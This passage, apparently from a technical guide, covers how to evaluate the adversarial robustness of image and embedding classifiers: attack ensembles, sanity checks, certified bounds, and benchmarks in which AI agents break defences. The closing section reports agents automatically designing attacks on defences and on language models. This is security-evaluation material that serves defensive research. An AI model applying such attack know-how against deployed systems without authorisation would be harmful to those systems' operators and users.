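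Running several attacks helps only if they differ. For example, running the iterative gradient sign method alongside PGD adds little. A minimum-norm or gradient-free attack complements PGD better.

Adapting an attack to distances usually means writing new code, which may contain mistakes. A simple control is to run the same code with the same settings on an undefended version of the network. If that network looks robust too, the attack is probably faulty. The Carlini-Wagner test by Panum and colleagues lacked this control.

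### Report a curve and the worst result for each input

Which of two models is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget, so an evaluation should plot accuracy over a range of budgets. The curve should start at a budget of zero, to show accuracy without an attack, and continue until accuracy reaches about zero. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, whereas a tester has to repeat a fixed-budget attack at several budgets.

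If the tester runs several attacks, the distance for each input should be the smallest that any of them found:

d(x) = min dₐ(x), over all attacks a

Suppose PGD misleads a system on 60 of 100 queries, and Carlini-Wagner, at the same budget, misleads it on 50, including 20 that PGD missed. Reporting only PGD, the stronger attack overall, would give an accuracy of 40%. But an attacker can choose the better attack for each query and succeed on 80, so the accuracy is at most 20%.

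The same applies to different settings of one attack. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests a defence for CLIP that includes a detector for attacked images. Its adaptive attack tries both to cause a wrong label and to avoid detection, and β sets the weight on avoiding detection. The defended model's accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% with β = 0, 27.2% with β = 0.1 and 34.7% with β = 1. A tester who tried only β = 0 and β = 1 would have overstated the accuracy by at least 7.5 points. Choosing the most effective β for each image might lower the accuracy below 27.2%.

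Readers can judge a result only if they know the attack's settings. For a Carlini-Wagner attack on an embedding network, these include the number of steps, the learning rate, the values of c and κ, the starting points, the anchors in the objective, and how often the attack updates those anchors.

The evaluators should also publish their code and the trained network. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the defences from one conference, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. But Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, could get the public code to work for only 46 of the 211 defence papers they selected.

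### Checks that reveal a failing attack

Some results are impossible, or at least very unlikely, if an attack is working properly. The table lists five checks.

| Check | Why it should hold | What a failure suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More steps or restarts don't lower accuracy | An attack that has converged has nothing left to gain | The attack stopped too early or got stuck |
| A very large budget brings accuracy to about zero | The attacker can replace the whole image | Useless gradients or an error in the code |
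| Accuracy never rises with the budget | A larger budget includes every smaller perturbation | The attack's settings don't suit the larger budget |
| An iterative attack beats a single-step attack | It can take the same step and then improve on it | A poor step size or gradient masking |
| A black-box attack doesn't beat a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | Gradient masking |

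Carlini and colleagues recommend testing convergence by doubling the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, white-box attacks at a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one evaluation needed a million. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step limit is hard to justify as part of the threat model. For a minimum-norm attack, the tester should check that extra steps and a wider range of c don't reduce the median distance.

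The large-budget check is stricter for a system that uses the nearest-anchor rule. An attacker with an unlimited budget can copy a stored image of a wrong class pixel for pixel. The copy's embedding is at distance zero from the stored image's, so the system gives the wrong label. Accuracy must therefore reach zero, unless the stored set contains the same picture under two labels. The pixel distance from a query to the closest stored image of a wrong class also gives an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, without running an attack. An attack that returns a larger distance has failed.

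The rule about larger budgets also applies across norms, and Panum and colleagues' l2 attack on the bird network appears to have broken it.

The comparison with black-box attacks works best input by input. If a gradient-free attack misleads the system on a query where PGD failed, that query is a good place to look for the fault. Even random noise can reveal a problem, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred inputs.

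Black-box attacks are a poor check on a defence that uses randomness, because the randomness disrupts them too. The tester can instead fix the random values, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then restore the randomness gradually. If the attack fails even with fixed values, something other than the randomness is stopping it.

### Why passing every check is not proof

Each check compares an attack with another version of itself or with another known attack. If all the attacks share a weakness, their results can agree and still be wrong. For example, Kira and colleagues' checks are otherwise careful, but they all rely on the same five preselected wrong images for each query.

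Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and point out that some of the strongest defences, such as standard adversarial training, don't. They planned to update the list as new mistakes became common, but the changelog in their repository records only the first version and a note about author order, so the list covers the mistakes that were common in 2019.

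A checklist can also become a formality. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers each item on the checklist. Under "threat model", it lists components the defence lacks, such as a detector or a denoiser, but does not state the attacker's goal or budget. It also counts the standard Carlini-Wagner attack as adaptive.

Independent testing helps because other researchers may think of attacks that the designers missed. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

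### What a Lipschitz constant can prove

For an embedding network f, the simplest proof of robustness uses the Lipschitz constant L from the previous section:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖, for all inputs x and x′

Suppose a is the anchor nearest to the input x, and every other anchor b is farther away by at least a gap g. A perturbation δ moves the embedding by at most L‖δ‖. By the triangle inequality, no distance to an anchor can change by more than that:

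Dₐ(x + δ) ≤ Dₐ(x) + L‖δ‖

D_b(x + δ) ≥ D_b(x) − L‖δ‖

Subtracting one line from the other gives

D_b(x + δ) − Dₐ(x + δ) ≥ g − 2L‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < g / (2L), so a remains the nearest anchor. Panum and colleagues prove this lemma. With a gap of 0.4 and L = 2, no perturbation smaller than 0.1 can change the nearest anchor. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the embedding can move away from one anchor and towards another at the same time. If the anchors lie on opposite sides of the embedding, at distances of 0.3 and 0.7, moving it 0.2 towards the farther anchor makes both distances 0.5.

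The bound is usually conservative, because the anchors rarely lie in exactly opposite directions. In the earlier plane example, with anchors at distances 1 and 3 and L equal to 1, the lemma certifies a distance of 1, but the smallest successful perturbation was 1.26.

Panum and colleagues' lemma gives a radius within which an input's nearest anchor cannot change. To change the label, however, an attacker must move the input closer to an anchor of another class than to any anchor of the correct class. Wu and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the distances to the nearest correct anchor and the nearest wrong one. Suppose two photographs of the right person are at distances 0.50 and 0.52 from the input, and the nearest photograph of a stranger is at 0.90. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 2, the gap between the two nearest anchors certifies a radius of only 0.005, while the gap between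 the nearest photographs of the two people certifies 0.1.

In verification, the attacker changes only one distance, so the factor of 2 disappears. If the distance is D and the threshold is θ, no perturbation smaller than |θ − D| / L can change the decision.

A small enough L is hard to find. The constants of a network's layers multiply, so 50 layers that each magnify a change by up to 1.5 give a bound of about 640 million. With a gap of 0.4, that bound certifies almost nothing. The network's true constant may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is impractical for large networks. Layers designed to preserve lengths keep L low, but Wu and colleagues say that networks built from them are hard to train.

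### Certified results for learned metrics

Robustness is easier to prove for the linear metrics that Wang and colleagues study, because their formula gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that brings an input closer to a given wrong-class sample than to a given correct-class one. With one nearest neighbour, the largest of these values over the correct-class samples is a lower bound on the perturbation needed to make a given wrong-class sample the nearest. The smallest of those bounds over all the wrong-class samples is a lower bound on the perturbation needed to get the input misclassified. With 11 neighbours, the sixth-largest and sixth-smallest values replace the largest and smallest.

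The next table gives error rates on MNIST with 11 neighbours. The "attack" columns show the share of images the system got wrong under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the system's predicted labels. The "certified" columns show the share for which the proof could not rule out an error. The true error rate lies between the two. NCA and LMNN are older methods that learn a metric to improve accuracy, and ARML is Wang and colleagues' robust method.

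| Metric | No attack | Attack, l2 budget 1 | Certified, l2 budget 1 | Attack, l2 budget 2 | Certified, l2 budget 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance | 3.1% | 10.4% | 36.0% | 20.4% | 81.4% |
| NCA | 2.7% | 12.0% | 52.8% | 33.0% | 98.6% |
| LMNN | 3.6% | 33.6% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| ARML | 3.2% | 7.7% | 27.6% | 16.0% | 76.0% |

At a budget of 2, ARML's accuracy is 84.0% under the attack, but its proven accuracy is only 24.0%. Either the attack missed many adversarial examples or the proven bound is too low.

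When the classifier uses one neighbour, Wang and colleagues can compute exactly the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. In that setting, ARML's true error rate was 22.2% at a budget of 1 and 75.7% at a budget of 2, close to the certified figures for 11 neighbours. This similarity may mean that the Boundary Attack was weak. But changing the majority among 11 neighbours may be harder than changing a single nearest neighbour, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the attack was weak.

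### Certified results for deep embeddings

Wu and colleagues' method, RetrievalGuard, limits L by adding noise. It replaces the embedding h(x) with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

h̄(x) = average of h(x + z), where z is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ

Two similar images have largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much, even if h itself changes abruptly. If no embedding is longer than F, and d is the gap between the nearest correct and nearest wrong anchors after averaging, the certified l2 radius is

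r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(½ + d / (8F))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For embeddings of length 1 and a gap of 0.4, r is about 0.25σ. The gap cannot exceed 2F, so r can never exceed about 1.35σ.

This limit is far below the budgets used in attack-based tests. Panum and colleagues, for example, attacked retrieval networks with an l2 budget of 4. Certifying that distance would require a σ of at least 3, even with the largest possible gap. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of that size would obscure the image. RetrievalGuard therefore cannot confirm the robustness that attacks at this budget seem to show, though this doesn't mean the networks lack it.

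A small certified l2 radius also guarantees little robustness in the l-infinity norm. Changing each of a photograph's 150,528 values by ε produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of 388ε. A certified l2 radius of 0.1 therefore covers such a change only up to 0.00026 per value, less than a tenth of a brightness step.

The proof also takes a lot of computation. A program can only estimate the average embedding from a finite number of noisy copies of the image. Estimating a 128-dimensional embedding to within 0.05 with 99.9% certainty takes about 12,600 passes through the network per image, according to Wu and colleagues' error bound. The certified radius must then shrink to allow for the estimation error.

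A certificate covers only the query, norm and stored set used to compute it. If the operator of a face-recognition system adds a person whose photograph lies close to an existing one, the gap may shrink, and the old certificate no longer applies.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can design adaptive attacks, despite the conclusion of *On Adaptive Attacks* that these "cannot be automated".

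*AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images to alter within a fixed l-infinity budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST). The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that experts rewrote as teaching exercises.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues built an agent that works in four steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models they tested on the original code in March 2025, it completed the steps for the following numbers of defences:

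| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
| --- | --- |
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with many steps | 11 |

The agent failed to get 20 defences running correctly. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Gradient masking was another obstacle. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

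By the conference version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July, newer models had improved the results:

| Agent | Teaching exercises broken | Original research code broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 are almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many defences in their original code. All these models are now well behind the best available, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

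An agent cannot be expected to score 100% on the benchmark, because some of the defences may be robust. An attack can also refute a published claim without meeting the benchmark's success criterion. AutoAttack refuted the accuracy claimed for Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but the network's accuracy under attack was still more than half its accuracy on unaltered images, so the attack would not count as a success.

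Agents can now also devise new attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

Anyone can verify an agent's successful attack by running the system on the altered images and counting the errors. How much a failed attack shows about robustness depends on which attack the agent used. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test, but Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only attack. A medical model that passes this test could still fail under PGD, whether a person or an AI agent carries out the audit.
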